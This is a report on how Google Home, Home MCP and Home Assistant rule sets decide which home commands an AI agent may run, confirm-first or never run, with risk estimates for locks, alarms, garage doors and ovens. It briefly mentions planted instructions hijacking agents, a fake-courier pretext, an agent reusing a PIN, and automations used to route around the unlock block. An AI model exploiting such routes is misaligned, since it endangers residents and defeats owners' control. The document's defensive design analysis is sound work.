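Google's *Secondary User Verification* describes two kinds of *challenge* that the assistant makes before a command runs. One asks for a yes or no, and the other asks for a PIN. Google recommends the PIN for security devices and advises against relying on a yes.

Suppose somebody in the example house asks a Google speaker to unlock the front door:

1. Google sends the command to a server run by the lock's manufacturer.
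2. The server leaves the bolt where it is and replies that it needs a PIN.
3. The assistant asks the person for their security code.
4. The person says the code, and Google sends the command again with the code attached.
5. The server checks the code and, if it is correct, unlocks the door.

The manufacturer's server controls which actions are allowed. Google carries the messages and sets the minimum rules a manufacturer must follow to get its product certified.

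If the code is wrong, the assistant asks again. The manufacturer can stop accepting codes after too many failed attempts and send the person to its own app, but Google's guidance sets no maximum. A stranger with five guesses at a random four-digit code would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting it right. The code also doesn't identify the speaker, so a babysitter who overhears it can use it.

Google requires a PIN for these commands:

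- **Cameras:** switching them on or off.
- **Doors, garage doors, gates and windows:** opening or closing them.
- **Locks:** unlocking.
- **Alarms:** disarming, or cancelling a disarm.
- **Routers and other network equipment:** restarting it, updating its software or controlling the network.

The list is about security. Even the router is relevant to security, since restarting it could disconnect cameras that depend on it. The list doesn't include ovens, heaters or water valves.

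Google requires a PIN for opening a lock or disarming an alarm, but not for locking or arming. For cameras and doors, the requirement covers the whole on-off or open-close function. Read literally, the rule requires a PIN to close the garage as well as to open it.

Google requires a yes-or-no challenge only for temperature settings on air conditioners in Japan, and it gives no reason for the requirement. In its example of this kind of challenge, a person tells the assistant to put the air conditioner in heating mode, and the assistant asks whether they really want to set the heat to 28 degrees. The person never mentioned 28 degrees, so they might have missed that setting without the question.

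Manufacturers can add challenges to other commands, such as locking a door or arming an alarm. They can also make a challenge depend on the situation, and Google gives the example of requiring verification for a door only when a key fob, a small wireless tag, isn't nearby. The mandatory list has no exception for key fobs, however, so it is unclear whether Google would certify such a door without a PIN. A fob left in the hall might also count as "nearby" all night.

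Homey makes hubs that connect devices from different brands. Its *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant* describes how users turn on PIN protection, choose a four-digit code and select which devices it protects. Because owners select the devices themselves, they could protect the front door but forget the garage.

### Broader rules and the opt-out

Google's developer policies describe the requirement more broadly, calling for a second verification before any operation that could put a device in a "non-secure or disabled state". Their examples are unlocking a door, turning off a camera, disabling a security system and opening a device that may raise a safety concern. The verification can be a confirmation on a secured phone instead of a PIN.

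The policies and the mandatory list differ slightly. The policies mention only turning a camera off, while the list also covers turning it on. The policies' phrase about opening a device with a safety concern could include a water valve, because opening one can restart a leak, but valves aren't on the list.

For devices that connect through a manufacturer's cloud service, Google says the manufacturer may let owners opt out of the extra step once they have set up a second verification, provided it explains the choice precisely and clearly. This clause was still in the policies in March 2026, six months before Google opened its platform to outside agents. Opting out moves "unlock" from confirm-first to allowed for spoken commands.

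The policies address physical danger, but mostly before a product reaches anyone's home. Google asks manufacturers for a safety certificate for devices that pose a heightened risk, such as cooking appliances that get very hot. A certificate can show that an oven is well made, but not that it is empty when someone turns it on.

Manufacturers must also describe a device accurately. Google may remove a product that presents a space heater as a dimmable light. This rule helps with smart heaters but not with the fan heater in the grandmother's room, which runs from a smart plug. Google gives the example of a switch that may control lights, which should be listed as a switch, so a smart plug should presumably be listed as a plug whatever it powers.

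Google doesn't allow products that let people control a pool cover from inside the home, probably because someone indoors might not see a swimmer in the water. Google gives this and commands that make passenger vehicles move as examples of features that may break the law.

Google also has rules for apps that control Google Home devices through its programming interfaces, the Home APIs. Developers may not bypass the platform's safety protections, even by accident. They also may not offer or advertise an app for emergency response, or put users' physical safety at risk, "including algorithmically adjusting user devices such as thermostat settings" and smoke or carbon monoxide detectors.

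The last rule could ban every automatic change to a thermostat, or only changes that endanger somebody. The narrower reading seems more likely, because Google now lets outside agents reach thermostats. Developers would still have to work out which changes are dangerous. For example, lowering the heating by three degrees might save money in an empty house but harm a frail person who is at home.

The policies also require that users can easily reverse any change to a device's settings. That covers the device's state but not the consequences.

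### Google's phone apps

Google has two phone apps that can control a home, and they treat locks differently. Gemini, its general AI assistant, controls home devices through an extension. Google's help page says the extension can't perform some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors, but doesn't specify which.

When Google introduced the extension in 2024, a person who asked for an unsupported action got a link to the Google Home app, where they could control the device themselves. This response is close to the barred tier, because the assistant refuses the action and sends the person elsewhere. Willison (2024), in *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, quotes the notice that accompanied the extension.

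In the same notice, Google told people not to rely on Gemini for requests that could cause injury if they "fail to start or stop", which includes turning off a heater. Users have to recognise such requests themselves. The notice is two years old, and Google has since given Gemini many more home controls.

The Google Home app is less restrictive because a person chooses the exact command. Google offers a one-tap unlock setting for locks that use the Matter standard. 9to5Google reported that this kind of setting lets people unlock the door from the app without typing a passcode. The same front door could therefore need a spoken PIN through a speaker, unlock with one tap in the Home app, and stay locked if someone asks Gemini on their phone to open it.

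Google Home also lets owners limit what other residents can do. CE Pro's *Google Adds Granular Home Access Controls in Latest Google Home App Update* reports that owners can add children under 13 as members of a home and let them do basic things such as switch lights and play music. These limits apply to people, though, and an outside agent has the same permissions as whoever authorised it.

### Google's automations

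Automations are the older Google feature most like an unattended agent. Google's release notes, *What's new in Google Home* (Google, 2026), list what automations can do. Google generates the notes with help from Gemini and warns that they may need corrections.

In January 2026, Google began letting automations arm a security system, but noted "no disarm yet". It also let them start, stop, pause and resume appliances such as washing machines and coffee machines, but not smart ovens.

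There is little evidence that the oven's exclusion is a fire-safety rule. The same feature also excluded robot vacuums and mops, and the oven exclusion covered stopping as well as starting. The word "currently" in Google's note, like "yet" in the note on disarming, suggests unfinished work more than a settled prohibition.

Those limits may have changed. In May 2026, Android Central's *Google Home rolls out a hassle-free automation update* reported that Google was expanding automations to cover "Security & Access" and more ways to start and stop appliances.

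The January update also let automations turn a specific device on or off. An owner could have an automation switch on a plug that powers a heater, even though ovens were off-limits.

Voice commands have different rules. Since March 2026, people have been able to ask Gemini for Home, the assistant on Google's speakers, to preheat a smart oven. Google doesn't require a challenge for ovens, so a manufacturer could let the command run without a PIN or any confirmation. The person who asks is probably at home, while someone who scheduled an automation may be away when it runs.

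Google has also made triggers less exact. A February update lets an automation start when a sensor detects a leak. A May update lets one start when a camera recognises an event the owner has described in words, such as "Amazon delivery" or "kids walk up to door". The owner still chooses the command in advance, but a model detects the event, so the automation also runs if the model mistakes a neighbour for a courier.

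### Outside agents and Home MCP

On 16 September 2026, Google opened early access to Home MCP, which lets any outside agent that supports the Model Context Protocol read and control devices in Google Home. Google names four such agents: Claude, OpenClaw, Hermes and its own Antigravity (Constantin, 2026, *Google Home opens up to Claude, OpenClaw and any other MCP agent*).

Early access is limited to US subscribers to the $20-a-month Premium Advanced plan who use the service in English. Xataka's *Google ya permite a cualquier agente de IA que controle tu casa* reports that Google has not decided whether to extend it to other plans or countries.

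Setting it up takes some effort. The owner has to:

1. Create a project in Google Cloud, the company's service for software developers.
2. Enable access to the home and configure a consent screen.
3. Create credentials for the agent and publish the app.
4. Sign in and grant the agent permission.

Google suggests asking the agent to do the configuration, so the agent may help set up its own access, although the owner still has to approve it at the end. When Home MCP opened, Google's prompt for this still pointed to a test version of the service, which Constantin takes as a sign of how early the product is.

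Google gives connected agents broad read access by default. An agent can reach every device in the home, along with its event history. Google's early testers had agents summarise footage from several cameras, count loads of laundry and report what the children did after school.

The published accounts agree on only one command that Google blocks, which is unlocking doors. AI Central's newsletter article *Agents At The Door* says the block holds whatever other permissions the owner grants. In the example household's terms, "unlock" is barred for outside agents but only confirm-first for a person speaking to a Google speaker.

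The full list of blocked actions is less clear. Xataka describes protections that prohibit sensitive actions "such as" unlocking doors, which leaves room for others. The accounts don't settle several questions that matter for the ten commands:

- Can an agent open a garage door, or does the block cover only locks?
- Can it disarm an alarm or switch off a camera?
- Can it turn on an oven, a heater or a plug?
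- If a command needs a PIN when spoken, does an agent's command trigger the same challenge?

The answer to the last question could determine how much protection the others need. If the challenge applies and the agent doesn't know the PIN, a person has to supply it. But if someone types the PIN into a chat with the agent, the agent may be able to reuse it later without asking.

It is also unclear whether agents can create automations. AI Central reports that Home MCP doesn't support this yet but that a future update will. Xataka says an agent with access to a home's history could create automations, though perhaps only as a general possibility. If agents can create automations, they might be able to use them to get around the block on unlocking.

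Google limits how often agents can send requests, but the reports give no figure, so it is hard to say whether the limit would stop an agent from switching a bedroom light on and off all night.

Google warns that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour", depending on the agent. Taylor Lehman, a product manager for Google Home, advises people to read the developer policies and terms of service first, according to Digital Trends. That advice suggests that the policies apply to owners who connect an agent, as does the requirement that they create a developer project during setup. A household might then have to follow rules that Google wrote for companies, including the one on adjusting thermostats by algorithm.

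### The ten commands compared

Home Assistant leaves more of the choice to the owner, so the table lists three rule sets people have written for it, including mesa-core's defaults.

For spoken commands, "allowed" means Google requires no challenge, although a manufacturer can add one. "Not stated" means the answer isn't clear from the published rules or accounts discussed above. "Not researched" doesn't indicate anything about a platform's rules.

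| Command | Google: speech | Google: automations | Google: outside agents | Mesa-core | *Childproofing the Control Plane* | *Home Control Policy Layers* | Alexa, Apple Home, SmartThings, Home Assistant defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Not researched |
| Lock | Allowed | Not stated | Not stated | Barred | Barred | Confirm-first | Not researched |
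| Unlock | Confirm-first (PIN) | Not stated | Barred | Barred | Barred | Confirm-first | Not researched |
| Arm alarm | Allowed | Allowed | Not stated | Barred | Barred | Confirm-first | Not researched |
| Disarm alarm | Confirm-first (PIN) | Unsupported in January 2026 | Not stated | Barred | Barred | Confirm-first | Not researched |
| Oven on | Allowed | Unsupported in January 2026 | Not stated | Confirm-first | Barred | Not stated | Not researched |
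| Oven off | Allowed | Unsupported in January 2026 | Not stated | Confirm-first | Barred | Not stated | Not researched |
| Portable heater on, by smart plug | Allowed | Allowed | Not stated | Confirm-first | Barred | Allowed | Not researched |
| Close water main | Allowed | Not stated | Not stated | Confirm-first | Barred | Not stated | Not researched |
| Open water main | Unclear | Not stated | Not stated | Confirm-first | Barred | Not stated | Not researched |

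The columns agree most on the least and most risky commands. Every column with an answer for the light command allows it, and none lets an agent or assistant unlock the door or disarm the alarm without a person's involvement, unless the owner has opted out of Google's PIN. The rows for six of the other seven commands each include all three tiers.

Some of these differences come from defaults. *Childproofing the Control Plane* bars the oven and the water main only because its short example policies never permit them. Under Google's speech rules, by contrast, a command needs no challenge unless Google or the manufacturer adds one. Neither result is evidence that anyone assessed the risk of closing a water main.

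The columns also cover different situations. A person using a Google speaker has just asked for the command and is usually in the house, while an outside agent may act when everyone is asleep. This could explain why Google allows a spoken "unlock" with a PIN but refuses the command from an outside agent, though the accounts of Home MCP don't give Google's reason.

Opposite commands are treated differently mainly in Google's speech column, where locking and arming are allowed but unlocking and disarming require a PIN. The three Home Assistant rule sets put both commands in a pair in the same tier. No column treats "oven off" more leniently than "oven on", even though turning an oven off rarely hurts anyone.

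## Locks, garage doors and alarms

None of the rule sets compared so far lets an agent unlock the front door by itself. They disagree on whether a person's approval is enough to allow it, and whether locking the door needs the same restriction. With garage doors and alarms, a command that makes the house more secure can also injure someone inside.

### Unlocking the front door

*Childproofing the Control Plane* bars unlocking and compares the rule to a lock on a medicine cabinet. *Home Control Policy Layers* instead requires confirmation because unlocking affects physical security and access. The two papers describe much the same danger but differ on whether approval addresses it.

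Barring an agent from opening a door unattended still leaves the owner other ways to open it, so the only drawback is the extra trouble of using the next best one.

Suppose a courier rings the bell at 14:00, when both adults are at work and the grandmother is out. If the agent is barred from unlocking the door, one of the adults can do it in the lock's app, which takes perhaps half a minute longer than approving the agent's request. A good approval prompt could resolve most of the ambiguity in "Let the delivery person in" by naming the door, showing the doorbell camera's picture and offering to relock after two minutes.

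But a parcel is also an obvious pretext. Someone expecting one will probably approve a request that began with a fake courier message. In the earlier cost table, a person caught 80% of wrong "unlock" commands, which left £2 of expected harm each time. If the pretext cuts the catch rate to 50%, the expected harm rises to £5, which is a lot to pay for half a minute.

Suppose the seven-year-old comes home without a key to an empty house in January. If a parent answers the phone, the parent can unlock the door from the app, so the ban on unattended unlocking again does very little harm. If neither parent answers, a confirm-first rule would also leave the child outside. An agent could help only if it were allowed to unlock the door without confirmation, and it would have to be sure that the person outside was the child, so giving the child a keypad code would be simpler.

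A medical emergency is the best reason to let the agent unlock the door unattended. If the grandmother collapses while the adults are unreachable, an ambulance crew may have to break down the door, and the lost minutes could matter. But recognising a collapse is difficult. In the simulated-house tests described earlier, one model called emergency services for a sleeping resident.

Suppose the agent wrongly suspects a collapse once a month, and a real one happens once in ten years. Over those ten years, the agent would unlock the door needlessly 120 times. If the lock relocks after five minutes, the door would be unlocked for ten hours in total, which is 24 times the 25-minute window in the earlier theft example. A thief had a 1 in 100 chance of trying the door in that window, so the chance of a thief trying it during one of these false alarms is roughly 1 in 5 over the ten years. An automation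 that unlocks the door when the grandmother presses a pendant would probably cause far fewer false alarms, and it doesn't rely on the agent's judgment.

These reasons best support barring the agent from using "unlock". Someone who is available to approve a request loses only seconds by unlocking the door themselves, and if nobody answers, the door stays locked under confirm-first too. "Unlock" should become confirm-first if a resident regularly needs to let carers in and can't reach the door or manage the app, provided that the platform collects the approval itself and checks who gave it.

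Local crime rates have little effect on the risk rating. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* (2025), a summary of the US crime survey, gives 181.6 property crimes per 1,000 urban households and 48.3 per 1,000 rural ones, compared with 97.6 overall. These figures include car theft, so they are only a rough guide to break-ins. Scaling the theft example's 1 in 400 chance by these rates gives about 1 in 215 in urban areas and 1 in 810 in rural areas. Both fall in the same band of the EU grid and are rated high.

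Police records would underestimate the total, since victims reported only 41% of burglaries and trespasses. The true total is about 2.4 times the reported one. News From The States reports that the US burglary rate fell between 2023 and 2024, but a normal yearly drop rarely changes a rating because most of the grid's bands span a factor of ten.

### A child's access and an agent's

Google lets young children unlock the door but blocks outside agents from doing so. When Google introduced the child accounts described earlier, it said a child could use one to "unlock the door when they get home from school". It gave no lower age limit, so the seven-year-old in the example household might qualify.

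According to Google's help page, only a parent in the family group can invite the child to the home, and an administrator can remove people from it. Access to history and settings is off by default, so the child can unlock the front door but can't look up when it was last opened, switch off a camera or edit an automation. An outside agent, by contrast, can read the history of every device in the home but can't unlock the door.

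Better judgment does not explain the difference well. A stranger could talk a seven-year-old into opening a door, and most participants in the survey by He and colleagues would not have given an 8-year-old unrestricted use of household devices. Selora AI, which makes home-control software, takes a different view from Google. Its software refused "open locks" requests from everyone, and a proposal to relax that rule would give parents full access but limit children and guests to read-only or restricted access.

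There is more reason to give a child access to a lock than an agent, because a child without access may be stuck outside in the rain, while an agent never needs to get in. The child also taps a button for one particular door, so no software has to work out what "let me in" means.

Also, a stranger who wants to trick a child has to reach that child, whereas one planted instruction could work on agents in thousands of homes. This seems the strongest reason for a platform, as opposed to a single family, to treat agents and children differently.

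These reasons justify letting a child in after school, but not everything the child's account seems to permit. The limits listed on Google's help page include neither a time of day nor a requirement to be near the door, so a seven-year-old with a tablet could presumably unlock the house from bed at 3 a.m. Restricting the child's access to the afternoon would keep nearly all of the benefit.

### Locking it again

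Locking is usually treated as the safe direction. Google, for example, pairs it with an optional yes-or-no question instead of a PIN.

Some sources restrict locking as well as unlocking. Automated Home's *Why giving AI total control over Home Assistant*, an article written with AI assistance, would leave both, along with alarm arming, to people. It argues that an agent's actions are "irreversible and often silent", which is true of letting a burglar in, but somebody can usually undo a lock. Its better argument is that an attacker could lock the residents out by using an agent that holds one access token for the whole house.

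PolicyLayer's *High-risk tools in HomeAssistant MCP* reaches a similar result by rating tools instead of commands. PolicyLayer sells software that sits between agents and their tools. It rates 9 of 13 Home Assistant tools as high risk, including one for robot vacuums and one that handles locking, unlocking and unlatching together. An owner can see from a rating this broad that a tool deserves a rule, but not which of its commands to restrict.

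Locking can still hurt people. Suppose the agent locks up at 23:00 while the grandmother is outside at the bin. Say there is a 1 in 1,000 chance over ten years that this happens on a freezing night when she has no key or phone, and a 1 in 20 chance that nobody hears her before the cold endangers her life. The combined chance of this level 4 harm is 1 in 20,000, which the EU grid rates as high. With these invented numbers, locking gets the same rating as the accidental theft.

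An inexpensive keypad on the outside can lower the rating. If she fails to get in with her code only 1 time in 20, the probability drops to 1 in 400,000 and the rating drops to medium.

In a fire, the danger of a locked door depends mainly on whether people inside need a key to open it. Many locks have an inside knob that anyone can turn without a key, so locking the door adds only a second or two to an escape. Others need a key on both sides. If the agent locks one of those at bedtime and the key is upstairs, the family may not be able to get out through that door.

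| Design of the lock | Getting out in a fire | Getting back in | Best tier for "lock" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knob inside, keypad outside | Turn the knob | Enter the code | Allowed |
| Knob inside, key outside | Turn the knob | Find a key, or wake somebody | Allowed when someone indoors can open the door, otherwise confirm-first |
| Key on both sides | Find the key | Find a key | Confirm-first |
| Motor with no manual release | Depends on power and electronics | Depends on power and electronics | Barred |

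The "lock" command belongs in the allowed tier for an ordinary lock with an inside knob. A fixed rule should stop the agent from locking any door while a smoke alarm is sounding. The tier should change if one resident uses the lock to shut another out. The person locked out then needs a way in that doesn't depend on the other's account.

### Garage doors: the burglar and the child underneath

A garage door is both a way into the house and a heavy moving object. Most permission schemes for agents deal only with the first. *Childproofing the Control Plane*, for instance, has a rule against opening the garage but none about closing it.

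*Mesa-core* is less consistent about security, because its defaults bar unlocking the front door but only require approval for the garage. Some manufacturers appear stricter. An installer in the Wyze forum discussion *Garage Door & Google Assistant / Gemini* reports that the two brands he fits don't support opening by voice assistant, though this is only one person's account.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) enforces safety rules for garage doors that grew out of children's deaths. CPSC's *43 Children Die Parents Urged To Replace Unsafe Garage Door Openers* reports that 43 children died under automatic doors between 1982 and June 1989 while trying to get out as the door closed. CPSC's *To Save Lives Homeowners Should Replace Non Reversing Garage Doors* puts the toll at at least 45 by June 1990, a count that overlaps with the earlier one. The children were between 2 and 14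 years old.

A federal standard followed in 1991. CPSC's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2018) summarises the main protections:

- The opener must be able to reverse a moving door within two seconds.
- It must accept an outside sensor, usually an electric eye that detects somebody in the doorway.
- If the door hasn't closed fully within 30 seconds, the opener must raise it again.
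- A person must be able to disconnect the opener by hand, usually by pulling a red handle.

The garage-door industry has used the phrase "unattended operation" for years. Matias (2020), who worked for the opener manufacturer Genie, explains that it covers both phone control and timers, because the person responsible may not be near the moving door. Someone pressing the button from an office usually can't tell whether it is safe to open or close the door.

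Industry policy on unattended garage door closing has changed. Hetzel (2006), in *Installing “Unattended Operation” GDO Devices*, reported that the US trade association DASMA considered automatic closing devices non-compliant with the safety standard, UL 325, but was working on new wording to cover them. By 2018, federal rules included requirements for openers controlled over the internet. In a later safety sheet, DASMA (2024) accepts timers and internet controls that meet the rules for such devices. In effect, unattended closing was once barred and is now allowed if the door has its own protections. This seems a good model for other household commands.

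Matias describes the protections required when a garage door is closed unattended. Before the door closes, a sound and a flashing light must warn people for at least five seconds. If the door fails to close fully after two remote attempts, the opener must ignore further remote commands until someone uses a local control. Unattended operation isn't permitted for one-piece overhead doors or swinging doors.

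The limit of two attempts is especially useful when an agent controls the door. An agent told to secure the house may respond to "door still open" by trying again, even though a child could be in the doorway. The opener itself enforces the limit, so the limit works even if the agent misunderstands the situation.

When everybody is out, a scheme based on security would restrict opening a garage door because a thief could walk in, and one based on injury would restrict it because nobody can see whether someone is near the door. The two schemes would treat closing differently. A scheme based only on security would allow it, much as it allows "lock", because closing keeps thieves out. A scheme based on injury would be strictest about closing, because the children were killed by closing doors.

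The type of check matters as well as the tier. Google requires a PIN to close a garage door by voice. A scheme based on injury risk might also make closing confirm-first, but a PIN only helps to establish who is asking. A parent at work can enter the right PIN and still close the door on a child. A warning sound and an electric eye protect the child no matter who gave the command.

Recent injury figures give a rough idea of the remaining risk. KABC's *Is your garage door dangerous?* (2024) reports more than 15,000 US garage-door injuries in the previous year, about 2,000 of them involving automatic doors. The broadcaster doesn't name its source or say how serious the injuries were. CPSC's 2018 notice estimates that 5 to 7 million openers are installed each year. If each lasts ten years, 50 to 70 million are in use, and the chance of an injury over an opener's life is about 1 in 2,500 to 1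 in 3,500.

On the EU grid, that is a medium risk for a level 2 injury and a high risk for level 3. The figures cover every use of an automatic door, including people who trap their own fingers, so the share due to unattended closing must be smaller. They also come mostly from doors with the protections already fitted, so they don't show how dangerous an unprotected door would be.

"Close garage" belongs in the allowed tier if the opener is certified for unattended operation and its sensors work. It should be barred for one-piece and swinging doors, older openers without an electric eye, and uncertified add-ons. If an add-on imitates a press of the wall button, the opener may treat the agent's command as local and skip the warning. The agent should also leave the door open if a car is running inside, because exhaust would build up.

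"Open garage" should be barred for the same reasons as "unlock". A securely locked door between the garage and the house would justify moving the action to confirm-first, because a thief who entered the garage could not then get into the house.

### Arming a burglar alarm

Arming looks as harmless as locking, but it depends more on the state of the house. Google's *Smart Home Security System Guide* covers what happens when somebody arms the alarm while a door is open. The manufacturer can choose among three responses:

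1. The system arms anyway, and the assistant mentions the open door or window.
2. The system refuses to arm and gives the reason.
3. The assistant says that the front door is open and asks whether the person is sure. The system arms only after a "yes".

Google tells manufacturers to include the question about open doors and windows when arming also requires a PIN. In its example, the person gives the PIN, then learns that the front and back windows are open and has to agree to continue. The PIN is evidence that the person is entitled to arm the system, and the "yes" shows that they know the windows are open.

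An agent arming the alarm at midnight may find a bedroom window open and have nobody to ask about it. Refusing to arm would leave every other door and window unprotected, so it is usually better to arm the alarm without that window and report the gap. If the agent reports only "armed", the family may think the whole house is protected. Home Assistant's *Alarm control panel* page lists a separate state for an alarm that deliberately skips part of the house.

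The command can also fail. Google asks for at least 97% reliability from security systems. A system that only just met that standard could fail to arm on about 11 nights a year, so the agent should check the alarm's state after sending the command.

Arming an alarm in the wrong mode can harm the people at home. Alarms commonly have a "home" mode, which covers the outer doors and windows, and an "away" mode, which also reacts to movement indoors. If the two adults go out for the evening and the agent concludes from their phones that the house is empty, it may arm the alarm in "away" mode while the grandmother and child are asleep. Either of them could then set it off by getting up.

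At 22:30 the grandmother gets up for a glass of water. A motion sensor detects her, and the alarm starts a short countdown during which she can disarm it. She may not know the countdown has started, or may not remember the code. If the siren goes off, she could fall in the dark while hurrying to stop it. A broken hip would be at least level 3 on the EU scale.

The agent can also make the opposite mistake and set the alarm to "home" after everybody has left. A thief who gets past the outer sensors can then walk around without setting it off. "Home" still protects better than no alarm, so it is the safer choice when the agent isn't sure who is in.

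The agent can arm the alarm in home mode unattended, but it should give a warning about anything left open. Arming in away mode should be confirm-first, unless the last person to leave has just told the agent that the house is empty. A family woken by several false alarms may eventually stop arming the system.

### Disarming it

The case against letting an agent disarm the alarm is even stronger than that against letting it unlock a door. A thief who opens an unlocked door may still trigger the alarm, but disarming removes the warning that would have cut the break-in short. Disarming also moves nothing in the house, so nobody is likely to notice it.

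The rule that PolicyLayer recommends for Home Assistant's alarm tool includes a maximum of ten calls a minute. That limit could stop an agent from setting off the siren repeatedly, but it wouldn't block the single disarm call that a burglar needs.

Barring the command causes little inconvenience in most homes, because residents can use the wall panel during the countdown. The command should move to confirm-first only for someone who can't reach or work the panel, and the PIN should go directly to the alarm, never through the agent. The grandmother might qualify if she often sets the alarm off at night, though arming it in the right mode would help her more.

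### Smoke and carbon monoxide alarms

Silencing a smoke alarm stops the noise but leaves the detector working, while switching the detector off also stops it sensing smoke. A rule that treats the two actions as one "turn off" command would either block a useful function or permit a very dangerous one.

"Silence smoke alarm" is best classed as confirm-first, with approval from somebody who can see the source of the smoke. The usual reason to silence an alarm is burnt toast, and the person who knows it is only toast is generally in the kitchen. An adult at work can't tell whether the smoke is from toast or a burning curtain. After an approved silence, the alarm should sound again automatically within a few minutes if smoke remains. If nobody in the house answers the request, the alarm should keep sounding, because the people inside may be asleep.

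Carbon monoxide is different because it has no colour or smell, so somebody in the room who feels fine has no good evidence that the alarm is false. An agent should not be allowed to silence a carbon monoxide alarm, even with that person's approval. Once everybody is outside and a professional has checked the house, the professional can silence it by hand.

An agent should also be barred from switching off either kind of detector. A family might have a good reason to want one off, such as dusty building work that keeps setting off the smoke alarm, but whoever does the work can cover or disconnect the detector and is there to put it back. An agent would have to remember to switch it on again, possibly weeks later and after several restarts. If it forgot, the harm might not appear until there was a fire.

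## Ovens, heaters and valves

Fire services record the causes of the house fires they attend, so estimates of the fire risk from ovens and heaters can use that data. Cooking is the most common cause. *Statistics*, a page from the US Fire Administration, attributes 46.7% of an estimated 343,000 US residential building fires in 2024 to cooking and 7.9% to heating.

Heating fires are deadlier, though. Carrier Management (2026) reports National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) averages of 37,365 home heating fires and 417 deaths a year between 2020 and 2024, or about 11 deaths per 1,000 fires. For cooking, the NFPA researchers Hall and McGree (2023), in *Home Cooking Fires*, give 3 per 1,000 between 2017 and 2021. The type of appliance matters even more:

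| Equipment | Deaths per 1,000 reported fires |
|---|---|
| Oven or rotisserie | 0.4 |
| Range or cooktop | 4.9 |
| Space heater or heating stove | About 17 |

The heater figure follows from the NFPA's shares, in which space heaters and heating stoves account for 47% of heating fires and 73% of the deaths. That figure includes wood stoves, which an agent can't light. USFA's *Heating Fire Safety* gives separate figures for portable heaters, which caused 3% of home heating fires but 41% of the fatal ones between 2017 and 2019. By those figures, portable heater fires were more than 20 times as likely to be fatal as other heating fires.

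Google's January 2026 automations, which excluded smart ovens but not a plug with a fan heater attached, were stricter about the less deadly device.

Campus Safety's *NFPA* (2025) reports that unattended equipment was a factor in 25% of cooking fires and 43% of the deaths between 2020 and 2024. These figures don't count remote commands. "Unattended" here means that nobody was watching the food, and most of those cooks presumably turned the knob themselves and walked away.

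Another of Hall and McGree's categories is equipment "unintentionally turned on or not turned off". It accounts for 7% of cooking fires and 11% of the deaths, or about 11,000 fires and 50 deaths a year. An agent could cause more of these fires by turning on an oven when nobody wanted it on, and prevent others by turning off an oven somebody forgot, but the records don't separate the two kinds of fire.

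These are also rates per fire, so they don't measure the risk of each use. A family may use its oven every day and its fan heater for one month a year, and nobody records the uses that don't start a fire. Fire statistics leave out burst pipes too, so the case for valves has to rest on how fast water escapes.

### Four oven commands

"Oven on" can mean starting a cold oven, keeping a hot one going or making it hotter. The hazards differ enough to rate each action separately.

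| Command | Best-supported tier | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Preheat | Confirm-first, with approval from somebody at the oven | Barred if nobody there can look inside |
| Continue for longer | Confirm-first | Allowed for one short extension while an awake adult is home |
| Raise the temperature | Confirm-first | Barred for the grill and the cleaning cycle |
| Switch off | Allowed | Very little, if the agent tells the cook |

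The main danger in preheating an oven is that something was left inside. The earlier scenario, in which a forgotten plastic tray causes a fire, rates as serious on the EU risk grid, or as high if we guess that such fires spread less often.

Hall and McGree's figures support the lower guess, because oven fires are less likely to spread outside the appliance. Suppose, as before, that the agent has a 1 in 10 chance of heating a forgotten tray, and that this always causes a fire big enough to report. At 0.4 deaths per 1,000 fires, the chance of a death is 1 in 25,000, which is still high.

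But level 4 also includes life-threatening injuries, and oven fires injure 11.5 people per 1,000 fires. If one in 20 of those injuries were life-threatening, the total would be about 1 in 10,000, which is on the border with serious.

Hall and McGree advise cooks to stay home while something is baking or roasting and to check it regularly. Frying, grilling and boiling need continuous attention. An agent that preheats the oven while everyone is at work goes against even the more lenient advice, unless somebody gets home before any food goes in.

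Extending the cooking time can be risky even when the oven has been on for an hour without trouble. An agent that adds ten minutes because the roast isn't done can do it again, and the cook may have fallen asleep. More than a quarter of the people killed by cooking fires were asleep. The limit should therefore apply to the total running time, not to each extension.

Raising an oven's temperature can make a safe dish hazardous, because baking paper that is fine at 180 °C may scorch or catch fire at 250 °C. According to Sub-Zero Group's *E Series Oven Remote Ready Setup with App*, the app can control a Wolf oven's grill and cleaning modes only after somebody starts them at the oven.

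Switching an oven off mostly risks spoiling a meal. GE (2014) promoted remote control of its wall ovens partly to people wondering "Did I leave the oven on?" The agent should tell the cook when it switches an oven off, so that nobody serves undercooked chicken.

Some ovens may not accept a remote command. Electrolux's *Why does my oven keep asking to confirm remote connection?* explains that opening the door of a running oven returns it to manual operation, so that nobody can remotely override a person who is cooking at home. That restriction makes sense for raising the temperature, but if it also blocks "off", the agent loses its most useful oven command when a cook checks the roast and then leaves the house.

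### What the remote-start button proves

Many connected ovens won't start remotely until somebody has prepared them by hand. Home Connect is an app service for several appliance brands, and its *Remote Start* sorts appliances into four levels. Coffee machines need no preparation once they are paired with the app. Ovens need somebody to press a button before each remote start. Washers, dishwashers and dryers also need a button press, and opening the door always cancels it. Hobs can't start remotely.

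The details vary by manufacturer and model. The table covers Home Connect's general rule, a 24-hour limit from the *Remote start* section of one oven manual, LG's instructions for *Remote Start*, the Wolf guide, and the *Home Connect® settings* section of a Thermador manual.

| Oven | Preparation at the oven | Effect of opening the door afterwards | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home Connect's general rule | Press the button | Cancels remote start, except in the first 15 minutes | 24 hours in one manual |
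| LG | Check that the oven is empty, close the door and turn a knob within 30 seconds | Prevents a start while the door is open | Not stated |
| Wolf | Check that the oven is clear, then open and close the door | Cancels remote start | None |
| Thermador, "permanent" setting | None | None | None |

A button press proves that somebody was at the oven, but whether it proves anything about the current contents depends mostly on whether opening the door cancels remote start. On a Home Connect oven, an adult could press the button at 17:00, a seven-year-old could put a plastic tray inside at 17:10, and the oven would still accept a remote start at 18:00.

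A Wolf oven would have cancelled the permission when the child opened the door. But Wolf's permission has no time limit, so a check on Monday could still let the agent start the oven on Thursday, when the person who checked is on a plane. No oven can detect whether that person looked inside.

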